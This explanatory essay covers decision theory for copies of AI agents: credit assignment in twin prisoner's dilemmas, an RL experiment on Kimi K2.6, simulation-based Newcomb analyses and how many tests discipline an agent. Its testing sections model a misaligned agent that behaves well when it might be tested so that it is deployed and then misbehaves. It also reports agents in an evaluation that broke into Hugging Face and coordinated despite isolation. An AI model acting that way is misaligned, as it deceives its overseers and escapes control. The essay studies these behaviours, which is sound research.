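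Since the copies share a policy, a and b are the same number p, and each copy earns 2p − p = p. The best shared policy is therefore to cooperate every time.

If the trainer credits each copy's action with that copy's own payoff, the first copy's update follows the slope of its payoff, 2b − a, with respect to a. That slope is −1 whatever the twin does, and the same holds for the second copy. Training therefore lowers p at every step until both copies defect and earn 0. If the trainer instead credits both copies with the sum of their payoffs, each action also gets credit for the 2 it gives the twin. The slope per copy is then −1 + 2 = +1, and training leads to cooperation.

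In the coin case, crediting each instance with only its own payoff was harmless because neither instance's action affected what the other earned. Here it leaves out the larger of an action's two effects, the one on the other instance's payoff. Dividing by the number of instances is a different error, since it gives a run the wrong weight but still includes everyone's payoff.

The same thing happens to learners that don't use policy gradients. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study value-based learners, which estimate the reward of each action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate, in environments where rewards may depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action for a learner that follows it.

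They prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy it converges to is ratifiable. In a symmetric game against a copy with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, only defection is ratifiable. For example, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time earns an average of 0.8 when it cooperates and 1.8 when it defects, so it moves towards defection and loses its overall average of 0.9.

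In other games, learning can settle on any of several policies. Suppose two copies get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Then always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, though the last earns each copy only 2/3 on average. Some learners may never settle. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against a copy, where the penalty for a loss was ten times the reward for a win, the learners kept shifting between actions in ever longer cycles.

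Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that could compare careful and aggressive driving by choosing one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so careful days look better. But once drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they start to cut these cars off, and the comparison no longer holds. The manufacturer needs to know the effect of adopting a policy, but the test measures only the effect of each action while the policy of choosing at random stays fixed.

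Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods to later work, but for the twin dilemma, the slope of −1 settles the question.

### Training Kimi against itself

In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported an experiment of this kind on Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6. The experiment tested whether a model trained to defect against its copies would also come to favour CDT in discussion.

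They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with another instance of the same model reading the same text. In one, two vendors at a fair sell the same goods, and each posts a card before opening that either keeps the standard price or slashes it. Most prompts used the payoffs above, though in some a lone defector earned 10. None contained words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the problem. In a sample from the start of training, it went through the standard argument for slashing the price, then kept the standard price because an identical vendor would do the same.

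Training sampled 16 answers to each prompt, graded each by the average points it would earn against the other 15, and subtracted the group's average grade. If some of the 16 cooperate and some defect, each defector scores 17/15, or about 1.13 points, more than each cooperator, whatever the split. With eight of each, defectors get about 1.07 and cooperators about −0.07. Subtracting the average of 0.5 leaves defectors with a positive score and cooperators with a negative one, so the update makes defection more likely.

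Training pushes answers towards defection because each answer gets no credit for the points it gives to the others. Subtracting the average doesn't cause this, although it does make a group in which everyone cooperates look the same as one in which everyone defects. Raw grades would give the same average push towards defection, with more noise.

Kimi's average reward fell over 70 steps of training, which one commenter read as a sign that the training algorithm had failed badly. The researchers replied that such algorithms improve a policy against fixed opponents, and that the final policy would score higher than the original against any given opponent. Reward can still fall during such training because a defector scores higher than a cooperator against any given opponent, but two defectors score lower than two cooperators. Whether the training failed depends on whether the developer wanted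 a policy that competes well or one that does well when every instance uses it.

### Did Kimi's views change too?

Kimi was asked which decision theory is correct 1,000 times before training and 1,000 times after, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often afterwards. It also answered the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a multiple-choice benchmark on problems in which an agent's choice is informative about similar agents. After training, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had favoured EDT.

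Only three of those 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors, larger groups or abstract principles, so the effect went beyond the situation Kimi had trained on.

It is less clear how deep the change went. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi never answered yes before training but did so in 18 of 20 samples afterwards. But when asked whether the forum LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that problem, Kimi answered no all 20 times both before and after training. If Kimi had firmly believed that cooperating is irrational, it should have answered both questions similarly. One commenter suggested that a model contains many possible characters and gives the opinion it expects its user to want to hear.

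Defecting against a copy isn't by itself evidence of CDT either, because an instance that uses EDT may also defect. Such an instance should cooperate here only if cooperating raises the probability that its twin cooperates by more than 1/2. If the model always gives the same answer, cooperating raises that probability from 0 to 1. But language models sample their answers, so two instances can choose differently. Let p be the model's probability of cooperating. An instance that considers every value of p equally likely would put the chance that its twin cooperates at 2/3 after cooperating and 1/3 after defecting. The difference is only 1/3, so it should defect. If it knows p exactly, its own action gives it no further evidence about its twin, so it should also defect.

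The paper presents its result as a demonstration that the effect is possible. The training was designed to produce the effect with few resources, and according to the paper, companies are very unlikely to train models on such direct copies of the twin dilemma. In more realistic settings, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker, though the amount of training is also much larger. Companies might also easily override the effect with further training. The paper gives no estimate of the effect's size in commercial models.

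There seems to be no independent replication yet. The nearest parallel is *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, by Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, who trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and then behaved more selfishly in other tasks too, such as the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money between itself and another. This supports the idea that the effects of narrow training can spread. It also suggests that Kimi may have partly learned to put its own score first, which could show up as support for CDT on a questionnaire about decision theory.

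### What other models say about decision theory

DTBench is based on a set of questions that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. The Kimi experiment was an attempt to answer their question of whether reinforcement learning in this kind of artificial environment would incline a language model towards CDT more broadly. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, besides the 130 about attitudes. Random guessing gets 40% of the 407 right. After training, Kimi still answered just under 90% correctly, so it hadn't simply lost the ability to reason about these problems.

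Stronger models have so far tended to be less sympathetic to CDT. In the Kimi note, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were asked for their favourite decision theory, and both named functional decision theory in all 100 samples. This theory, a relative of the updateless approach that solved the driver's problem, tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. DTBench doesn't distinguish functional decision theory from EDT, which limits what the benchmark's attitude scores can show about such models.

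If commercial training strongly rewarded copies for defecting against each other, we would expect the opposite trend. One of the benchmark's developers takes the trend as a sign that companies haven't yet done much training of that kind. That is a reasonable guess, but a model's answers about decision theory may also come from the texts it learned from or from other stages of training. The answers also don't show how models would choose when real rewards are at stake, which is why a reader of the note asked for a benchmark of behaviour.

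### Other ways to train for cooperation

One reply to the complaint about falling rewards is that a trainer can reward the team's total, as companies probably do when they train a model to work with subagents. A pair of cooperators then gets 2, a mixed pair gets 1 and a pair of defectors gets 0. The trainer has to compare pairs with other pairs, because if she used the average within each pair as the baseline, both members would always be average and training would not change the model.

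One commenter expected this kind of training to push models away from CDT, because the theories that recommend cooperating with a twin are the main alternatives a model has learned about. But a model could also learn to value the pair's total. Cooperating adds 1 to that total whatever the twin does, so an instance that uses CDT and values the total will also cooperate. Training Kimi on the same prompts with a team reward and then repeating the questions would help separate these explanations.

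A trainer can also reward whole policies instead of single actions. Evolution strategies do this by making many slightly altered versions of a model's weights and favouring the versions that score best. If each version plays against its own exact copy, a version that cooperates with probability p earns p, so the more cooperative versions win. If the versions play against each other, a version that cooperates with probability a earns 2b − a against an opponent that cooperates with probability b, so the less cooperative versions win.

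When a person or another model assigns the reward, the grader's reasoning matters too. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that maximises the score it receives from an overseer, who computes the expected value of the chosen action. Either the agent's decision theory or the overseer's may describe the agent's behaviour, depending on the situation. In the twin dilemma, an overseer who assumes that both copies act alike would score cooperating at 1 and defecting at 0. An overseer who holds the twin's action fixed would always score defecting 1 point higher than cooperating. Training would lead to cooperation under the first overseer and defection under the second, although each copy receives a score only for itself.

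### When should copies share a reward?

A developer who wants the best joint result has a strong reason to reward that result directly, because doing so is the only credit rule considered here that follows ex ante value under every payment rule. Individual credit is safe only if each instance's action leaves the other instances' payoffs unchanged. Otherwise it can teach instances to work against each other. The Kimi note warns of "turf wars" between agents that follow CDT, which could weaken the security of a company that runs many of them.

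But a shared reward is noisier, and the noise grows with the size of the team. Suppose ten instances each accept half the time and earn 1 for every acceptance. If each gets credit for the total, the variance of the update is 18 times what it would be with individual credit, even after the trainer subtracts the average total. When payoffs really are separate, a shared reward requires more training and has no benefit.

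In some situations, the copies should not act as a team. The payoffs for the two stalls at the fair leave out the customers' interests. A model trained to hold its price when it recognises a copy of itself running the other stall has learned to collude. If copies of one model represent rival sellers, or the two sides of a contract, each client needs a copy that counts that client's gains.

The more serious worry is that copies that learn to work for a common reward will keep doing so when nobody wants them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many communicated and cooperated. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research described agents that gave up their own score to gain information useful to the others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent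 Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that misalignment can be highly correlated across instances, so when one goes wrong in some context, others are likely to go wrong too. It suggests that training with subagents may have contributed.

OpenAI's report offers some support for that suggestion. In rare cases during training, agents without collaboration tools collaborated through other channels, and OpenAI believed this began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. A shared reward would explain why an agent gives up points for its peers. But an agent that has learned to follow a coordinator's instructions might also follow instructions posted by another agent, even without a shared reward. The incident alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it includes no comparison between otherwise similar models trained with and without a shared reward.

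Full credit, which gives each instance the total reward of its own run, does not reward helping other runs. Suppose an instance can give up 1 point of its own run's reward so that a separate run gains 2. Under full credit, the instance loses 1 point by helping, so training discourages it. Helping earns a net +1 only if the trainer pools rewards across both runs. The danger arises when every copy that an instance can reach in training is also a teammate, because "help my team" and "help my copies" then earn the same reward, and training gives the model no reason to learn one rather than the other.

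A developer could therefore include runs in which an instance meets a copy from a different task, and give the instance no credit for the copy's gains. This would remove the reward for helping outsiders but keep the reward for teamwork. It might not be enough, since Kimi's training also affected answers to questions that the training had never rewarded.

Individual reward also has a safety argument in its favour. The Kimi note suggests that models with secret aims would find some ways of seizing power harder if they followed CDT, because copies that don't trust one another to cooperate are worse at plans that need many of them. It also suggests that CDT may miss mechanisms that matter for avoiding the worst outcomes. Distrust between copies would be a fragile safeguard anyway, because copies that value the same outcome can cooperate under CDT too.

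## What if some instances are simulations or only similar?

Two identical instances follow the same policy because they run the same software on the same input. An agent's choice can also be linked to someone's prediction of it, to a simulation of the agent, or to a system that only roughly resembles the agent.

The standard example of a predicted choice is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box with either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a highly reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

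EDT recommends taking one box, because agents who do so almost always find the million. CDT recommends taking both, because the agent can no longer change what is in the opaque box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the box contains. The best policy ex ante is to take one box, provided we let the predictor's behaviour vary with the policy we are evaluating.

### Could the agent be the prediction?

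A predictor can work by running a copy of the agent. The agent then can't tell whether the boxes in front of it are real or simulated. In 2005, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was among the first to suggest that this changes what the agent should do. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine the idea's limits in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

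Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and cares only about real money. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. Under CDT, taking one box is therefore worth ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. CDT would recommend one box even if the agent thought it had only a 1% chance of being the simulation.

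Under this reasoning, the agent's choice determines only the prediction if the agent is in the simulation, and only the physical act if it is not. Functional decision theory instead has the agent choose as if its choice determined both.

A predictor might also work from a psychological profile, without running a copy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could still identify with the prediction, reasoning that anything certain to behave exactly as the agent does should count as a copy of it. This is harder to accept. Someone who thinks a profile has no point of view can still calculate with the resulting probabilities, but will not believe them.

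### A predictor that is right three times in four

Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if it takes both. Taking one box is then worth $750,000 on average, and taking both is worth $251,000.

Cooper and colleagues model this predictor with a coin toss. On heads, the predictor fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent therefore decides once on heads and twice on tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/3 under thirding and 1/4 under halving, which splits the 1/2 probability of tails equally between the two decisions.

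CDT now recommends taking one box with either belief, because $1,000,000 is so much more than $1,000. The beliefs lead to different choices if the transparent box holds $400,000. Taking one box is still better ex ante, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $650,000 for taking both. With thirding, CDT calculates the advantage of taking one box as ⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 400,000, or about $67,000, so the agent takes one box. With halving, the advantage is ¼ × 1,000,000 − ¾ × 400,000 = −$50,000, so the agent takes both.

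The predictor could instead always simulate the agent, then do the opposite of what the result suggests a quarter of the time. The agent is then the simulation with probability 1/2 under both halving and thirding, and taking one box in the simulation raises the chance of a million by only 1/2. CDT values taking one box at ½ × 500,000 − ½ × 400,000 = $50,000 more than taking both. So CDT with halving takes two boxes from the first predictor and one from the second, although each policy earns the same from either predictor. CDT with thirding takes one box from both.

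### When does a similar agent count as several copies?

Cooper and colleagues describe such links with a dependence function, which maps one's own policy to another agent's. If I take one box with probability p, F(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. For an exact copy, F(p) = p. For the predictor that is right three times in four, F(p) = ¼ + ½p.

Some dependence functions describe an agent that could be running simulations. It would draw a fixed number of actions from my policy, then choose its own action by a rule that looks only at that sample. If it draws N actions and cooperates with probability c(k) when k of them are cooperative, then

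F(p) = Σ c(k) × (N choose k) × pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

This is a polynomial in p and 1 − p without negative coefficients, and Cooper and colleagues prove that sampling can produce all functions of this kind and no others. For example, sampling cannot produce an agent that cooperates with probability (1 − 2p)². Such an agent never cooperates if I toss a fair coin (p = 1/2). Every sample is possible at p = 1/2, so the agent could not cooperate after any sample, yet the function requires it to always cooperate at p = 0. Any polynomial that stays strictly between 0 and 1 for every probability p can come from sampling.

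Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have been caught robbing a bank. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and the police wake her twice to ask whether she will testify. She counts as defecting if she defects at either waking. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates.

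Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would act this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, then took the majority's action with probability 5/6 and the other action with probability 1/6. Two wakings would involve six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a 6/7 probability of being simulated.

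If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is one of the three simulations at a waking, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that waking from 1/6 to 5/6. Dorothea gains 3 from this if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has probability F(p). Altogether, cooperating is worth

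(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2

more than defecting. Multiplying by 7 gives the slope of her ex ante value, 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

Her best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which earns 2.19. Always cooperating and always defecting each earn 2.08. With the simulations, CDT with thirding no longer gives her a reason to leave the best policy. But it also gives her no reason to leave two others: always defecting, and cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy and earns 1.68.

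### A belief rule for smooth dependence

In a second version, Dorothea also takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time. If she would cooperate with probability p without the drug, she cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.8p with it. Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.1 + 0.8p), so the chance that she cooperates both times is also 0.1 + 0.8p.

A square root is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of samples can produce Theodora's behaviour exactly, but larger numbers of samples can approximate it more closely. Cooper and colleagues prove that for any continuous dependence function, the best policies in these approximations approach the best policies in the original problem as the number of samples grows.

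They also give a rule that needs no simulations, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. It applies if the dependence function is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere. Each agent whose policy depends on mine gets a weight ρ, and the rule includes an assumption about what my choice would do if I were that agent. Let τ(C) be the probability that it would cooperate if I chose to cooperate, and τ(D) the probability if I chose to defect. For two actions, these must satisfy

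slope of F = ρ × [τ(C) − τ(D)] and p × τ(C) + (1 − p) × τ(D) = F(p).

The probability of being at a decision point is proportional to the weight ρ times the expected number of visits to that point. An exact copy can have a weight of 1, which gives ordinary thirding. An agent that runs three simulations can have a weight of 3.

For the second version, Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2 at each waking. Dorothea's probability of being herself is 0.8/4.8 = 1/6. If she is herself, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is Theodora at one of the wakings, cooperating raises the chance of two cooperative wakings by 0.2, which is worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Cooperating is therefore worth 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6 more than defecting, whatever p is, so she always cooperates. This is also the best policy ex ante, because her average earnings, 2.1 + 0.8p, increase with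 p.

The rule works in general because it reproduces the slope of ex ante value, as thirding does for exact copies. CDT combined with this rule therefore always accepts the best policy.

These probabilities probably don't describe what Dorothea should believe. She knows who she is and nobody is simulating her, yet the rule assigns probability 5/6 to her being her sister. The weights also aren't unique, since one can raise ρ and bring τ(C) and τ(D) closer together without changing what she does. A defender of EDT could say that CDT is using the correlation between the twins after all and calling it a belief about location. The result is still useful to a designer, who can use it to decide how strongly a similar system should count when she adjusts a policy.

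### Poisoned wine

No belief about location can fix CDT in every case. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent with a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor checked whether the agent's policy gave drinking any positive probability, and if so, poisoned the wine. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100.

The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that follows it knows that the wine is good. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is somehow the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. So if it gives any probability to being the real agent, under CDT it should drink.

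The proof makes only two assumptions about the agent's beliefs. First, the agent gives some probability to being an exact copy of itself that may exist, and believes that its choice there makes a difference. Second, it gives no probability to situations that never occur under its policy.

The problem arises because the dependence function jumps from 0 at p = 0 to 1 for any larger p. If the predictor instead ran the agent once and poisoned the wine if the simulation drank, the function would be smooth, with F(p) = p. The ex ante value would then be p(1 − 101p), and the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, which CDT with thirding accepts. To detect every positive probability of drinking, a predictor must be able to read the policy itself.

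### Different prompts and different sampling

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that one could treat a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, prompt and sampling settings. On that view, two instances with the same weights but different prompts are different programs, and each has some dependence function relative to the other.

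Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples, gives an example we can calculate. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and picks the first with probability p at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so a second instance at temperature 1/2 picks that answer with probability

F(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

At p = 1/2, the slope of F is 2. A small change in the weights that shifts the first instance's probability by one percentage point shifts the second's by two, so the second in effect counts as two copies. At p = 0.9, the slope is about 0.27, so the second instance counts as roughly a quarter of a copy, although it gives the first answer 99% of the time.

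Two prompts may get the same answer nearly every time for unrelated reasons, so frequent agreement doesn't show that one instance's policy depends strongly on the other's. To estimate the dependence, a developer would have to vary the policy, for example by testing several versions of the weights, and see whether the answers to both prompts change together.

At temperature 0, the model always picks its more likely answer, so F jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 1/2. This can make CDT fail in the same way as in the wine example. Suppose again that two unlabelled instances earn 1 if they divide tasks A and B between them. One samples at temperature 1 and picks A with probability p. The other runs at temperature 0 and picks A if p is at least 1/2. They earn 1 − p on average if p is at least 1/2, and p if it is lower, so the best policy is p = 1/2.

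Suppose an instance knows this policy but not its own temperature. If it is at temperature 1, the other instance will pick A, so it should pick B. If it is at temperature 0, the other will pick at random, so both tasks are equally good. CDT therefore recommends B as long as the instance gives both cases a nonzero probability. If the developer changed the weights so that the instances followed this recommendation, both would pick B and earn nothing.

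Cooper and colleagues also assume that agents randomise independently each time they act, and show that their results need this assumption. Instances that sample with the same random seed do not satisfy it.

### How many tests make an agent behave?

Simulation matters most in practice when developers test a system before they deploy it. Suppose an agent has to pass n tests, each by acting as its developer intends. If it fails one, it gets 0 and the developer doesn't deploy it. Once deployed, it gets 1 for acting as intended and 10 for acting otherwise. We assume throughout that it can't distinguish a test from deployment and doesn't remember earlier tests.

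All its decision points then lie in one information set, so its policy is a single number g, the probability of acting as intended. It passes all the tests with probability gⁿ, and once deployed it earns g × 1 + (1 − g) × 10 on average. The ex ante value is

V(g) = gⁿ(10 − 9g).

With one test, this is the absent-minded driver's problem with different payoffs. Misbehaving in the test is like taking the first exit, and misbehaving in deployment is like taking the second.

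The slope of V is gⁿ⁻¹ × [10n − 9(n + 1)g], which is zero at

g = 10n / (9(n + 1)).

The best g is therefore 5/9 with one test and 20/27 with two. It reaches 1 with nine tests and stays there with more, since a probability can't exceed 1.

| Tests | Best g | Chance of deployment | Chance that the agent is deployed and misbehaves | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
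| 1 | 0.56 | 56% | 25% | 2.78 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 55% | 14% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 68% | 5% | 1.13 |
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

Tests improve the agent's behaviour because it makes one decision for n + 1 occasions. Misbehaviour benefits it on only one of them and ends the run on any of the others. Calculating from the instance's own beliefs gives the same threshold. With nine tests and an agent that always acts as intended, thirding puts the probability of being deployed at 1/10. Misbehaving would gain 9 with probability 1/10 and lose 1 with probability 9/10, so the expected gain equals the expected loss.

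If good behaviour in deployment is worth a positive amount γ to the agent and misbehaviour is worth a larger amount β, the agent always acts as intended once the number of tests is at least β/γ − 1. If misbehaviour is worth a thousand times as much as good behaviour, this requires 999 tests.

These figures assume that the agent finds its best policy. With two or more tests, always misbehaving is also an equilibrium under CDT with thirding. An agent that always misbehaves expects to fail the next test anyway, so it gains nothing by passing this one. It never reaches deployment, which protects the developer but leaves her without a usable system.

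### Screening and disciplining

An agent that gets 1 for behaving well in deployment would rather be deployed and behave than not be deployed. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a worse case. A developer doesn't know whether her agent is aligned (shares her goals) or misaligned. In deployment, a misaligned agent gets R for its preferred action and −1 for the one she wants. She gets G if the agent does what she wants and −1 if it doesn't. Both get 0 if she doesn't deploy it.

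If the developer deploys only agents that pass all n tests, a misaligned agent's ex ante value is gⁿ(R − (R + 1)g), and its best policy is

g = nR / ((n + 1)(R + 1)).

g stays below R/(R + 1) however many tests there are, because above that level the agent would rather not be deployed. With R = 10, the limit is 10/11. The agent acts as intended 76% of the time with five tests and 87% of the time with twenty. It passes all five tests about 25% of the time and all twenty about 6% of the time. An aligned agent always passes, so if a fifth of agents are misaligned at the outset, only about 1.4% of those that pass twenty tests are misaligned.

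Chen and colleagues distinguish two effects of testing. Tests screen agents, because misaligned ones sometimes reveal themselves before deployment. Tests also discipline agents, because an agent that wants to be deployed has to behave well often in tests, and since it can't tell tests from deployment, it will behave well when deployed too.

The payoffs determine which effect is more valuable. The developer gains from deploying a misaligned agent only if it acts as she wants with a probability above 1/(G + 1), and the agent gains only if that probability is below R/(R + 1). Both can gain only if R is greater than 1/G. Otherwise, her best option is to screen out every misaligned agent.

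Suppose G = 1 and R = 10. The developer gains from deploying the agent if it does what she wants more than half the time, and the agent gains if it does so less than 10/11 of the time. If she required a perfect record over many tests, no misaligned agent would pass, and both would lose these gains. She could instead deploy any agent that acts as intended in at least 90% of the tests. A misaligned agent's best policy is then to act as intended slightly more than 90% of the time, so that it almost surely passes. She earns about 0.8 from deploying it, compared with 0 from screening it out. With the ideal threshold, she would earn up to 9/11, or about 0.82.

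This requires the developer to commit in advance to a number of tests and a deployment rule. Chen and colleagues show that, with enough tests, she can come as close as she likes to the best possible result, whether that means screening or disciplining. If she can't commit, she can still screen, but in equilibrium she can earn at most what perfect screening would give her. Screening also works if the agent receives imperfect information about its place in the sequence, provided she can commit.

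A developer could also create uncertainty without making the agent forget, by choosing the number of tests at random. An agent that remembers two tests would still not know whether a third is coming. This works as well as forgetting if the developer can commit to the procedure in advance. Otherwise the tests are worthless, because the method sometimes requires her to deploy an agent that may be misaligned and, if so, will certainly misbehave, and she would prefer not to deploy it when the time comes.

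These results describe agents that work out their best policy, so they don't predict how a particular language model would respond to more tests.

### Random tests and several scenarios

Tewolde and colleagues include testing problems of this kind in their 2026 benchmark. In a simple one, misbehaving in deployment again pays 10 and acting as intended pays 1. There are at most two tests, and before each the tester goes ahead with probability 4/5. The agent therefore faces no test with probability 0.2, one with probability 0.16 and two with probability 0.64, and its ex ante value is

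(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

The best g is about 0.55, compared with 0.74 when two tests are certain, and it earns 2.43. Because the tester sometimes deploys the agent untested, always misbehaving now earns 2 and is a local optimum. An agent that improves its policy in small steps could stop there, and a fifth of the agents that did would be deployed.

The benchmark also includes decision problems with several scenarios. A developer might test a self-driving car in the city, on the highway, off-road and in bad weather, or a language model on essays, code and emotional support. The agent can observe which scenario it is in but not whether it is being tested, so each scenario is a separate information set. Deployment can last for several rounds. An agent may then behave well throughout one scenario, even where misbehaving would benefit it, to improve its chance of being deployed and misbehaving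 in another. Good behaviour in the first scenario is therefore no evidence of how the agent will act in the second.

### When agents simulate each other

A tester can use an agent's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation to control it, but this uncertainty could also help two agents trust each other. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two AI agents about to play a prisoner's dilemma once. We can use the payoffs from the earlier twin dilemma: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and 2 for a lone defector. The agents need not be copies or even similar. Before they choose, a device simulates their meeting and shows them both the result.

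A single simulation doesn't help agents cooperate, because agents that have just watched one know that they are real and defect regardless of what they saw. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents use the device too, and the agents in that simulation, and so on. The chain ends because each request has a small chance of failing, such as 1%. The pair whose request fails must act at once. The pair one level up watches them and then acts, the next pair sees both results, and this continues up to the real pair. Only the real pair's actions determine the payoffs, and all the agents care only about those payoffs.

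Suppose both agents cooperate if they have seen only cooperation in the simulations below them, and otherwise defect. Let p be the probability that the device agrees to a request. An agent that has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1 − p. If it is real, defecting earns 2. If it is simulated, the pairs above will see the defection and defect too, so the real pair gets 0. Defecting is therefore worth 2(1 − p) on average and cooperating is worth 1, so cooperating is better if p is above 1/2. With p = 0.99, defecting is worth 0.02.

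The same reasoning sustains cooperation when people meet repeatedly, and Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two situations are strategically equivalent. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, because the agents in it act before anyone else and have seen nothing. Each level up corresponds to a later round, in which the players know what happened in all the earlier ones, and the real meeting corresponds to the last round.

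If we number the rounds from 0, the probability that round k is the last, and so the one whose payoff counts, is pᵏ(1 − p). In an infinitely repeated game, every round's payoff counts, but players usually value later rounds less. If each round is worth p times as much as the one before and the weights add up to 1, round k has weight pᵏ(1 − p). Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, so both games have the same equilibria.

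The equivalence also holds for an agent inside the game. However many simulations it has watched, it is n levels below reality with probability pⁿ(1 − p), which is also the probability that a repeated game of uncertain length will last exactly n more rounds. Thirding and double halving agree on this because an agent never makes the same decision twice. When it chooses its action, it knows how many simulations lie below it, and only one pair in the chain has seen that number. If agents instead had to consent before each further simulation, without knowing how often they had already done so, the two rules could disagree.

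Each agent cooperates here because the other may see its action, which is a valid reason under CDT. The agent doesn't need to treat its choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do.

Repeated games also have many other equilibria, and so do games played with the device. Mutual defection is still one. Others are unfair, such as one in which an agent insists on defecting alone whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and punishes any refusal. By a standard result called the folk theorem, if p is close enough to 1, almost any outcome is possible in equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force it down to. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if they all expect to gain from it, because each would have to hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate.

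A fixed limit on the number of simulations can undo the cooperation. If the device allows at most three and agrees to each with probability 0.8, the four possible rounds have weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. Agents that have watched three simulations know that they are real, so they defect. Agents that have watched two know that any pair above them will defect regardless, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the deepest simulation. In a prisoner's dilemma, the device therefore needs either no limit or a limit that the agents don't know.

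The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where they are confident that the agents meet this condition. Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did, but each worries that the other will hold back. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each gives her a program that reads the list of donations from the simulations nested below it and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the nested simulations on her computer and donates the amounts that the top-level programs output. The programs receive only that list, so nothing in their input shows whether their output will become a donation.
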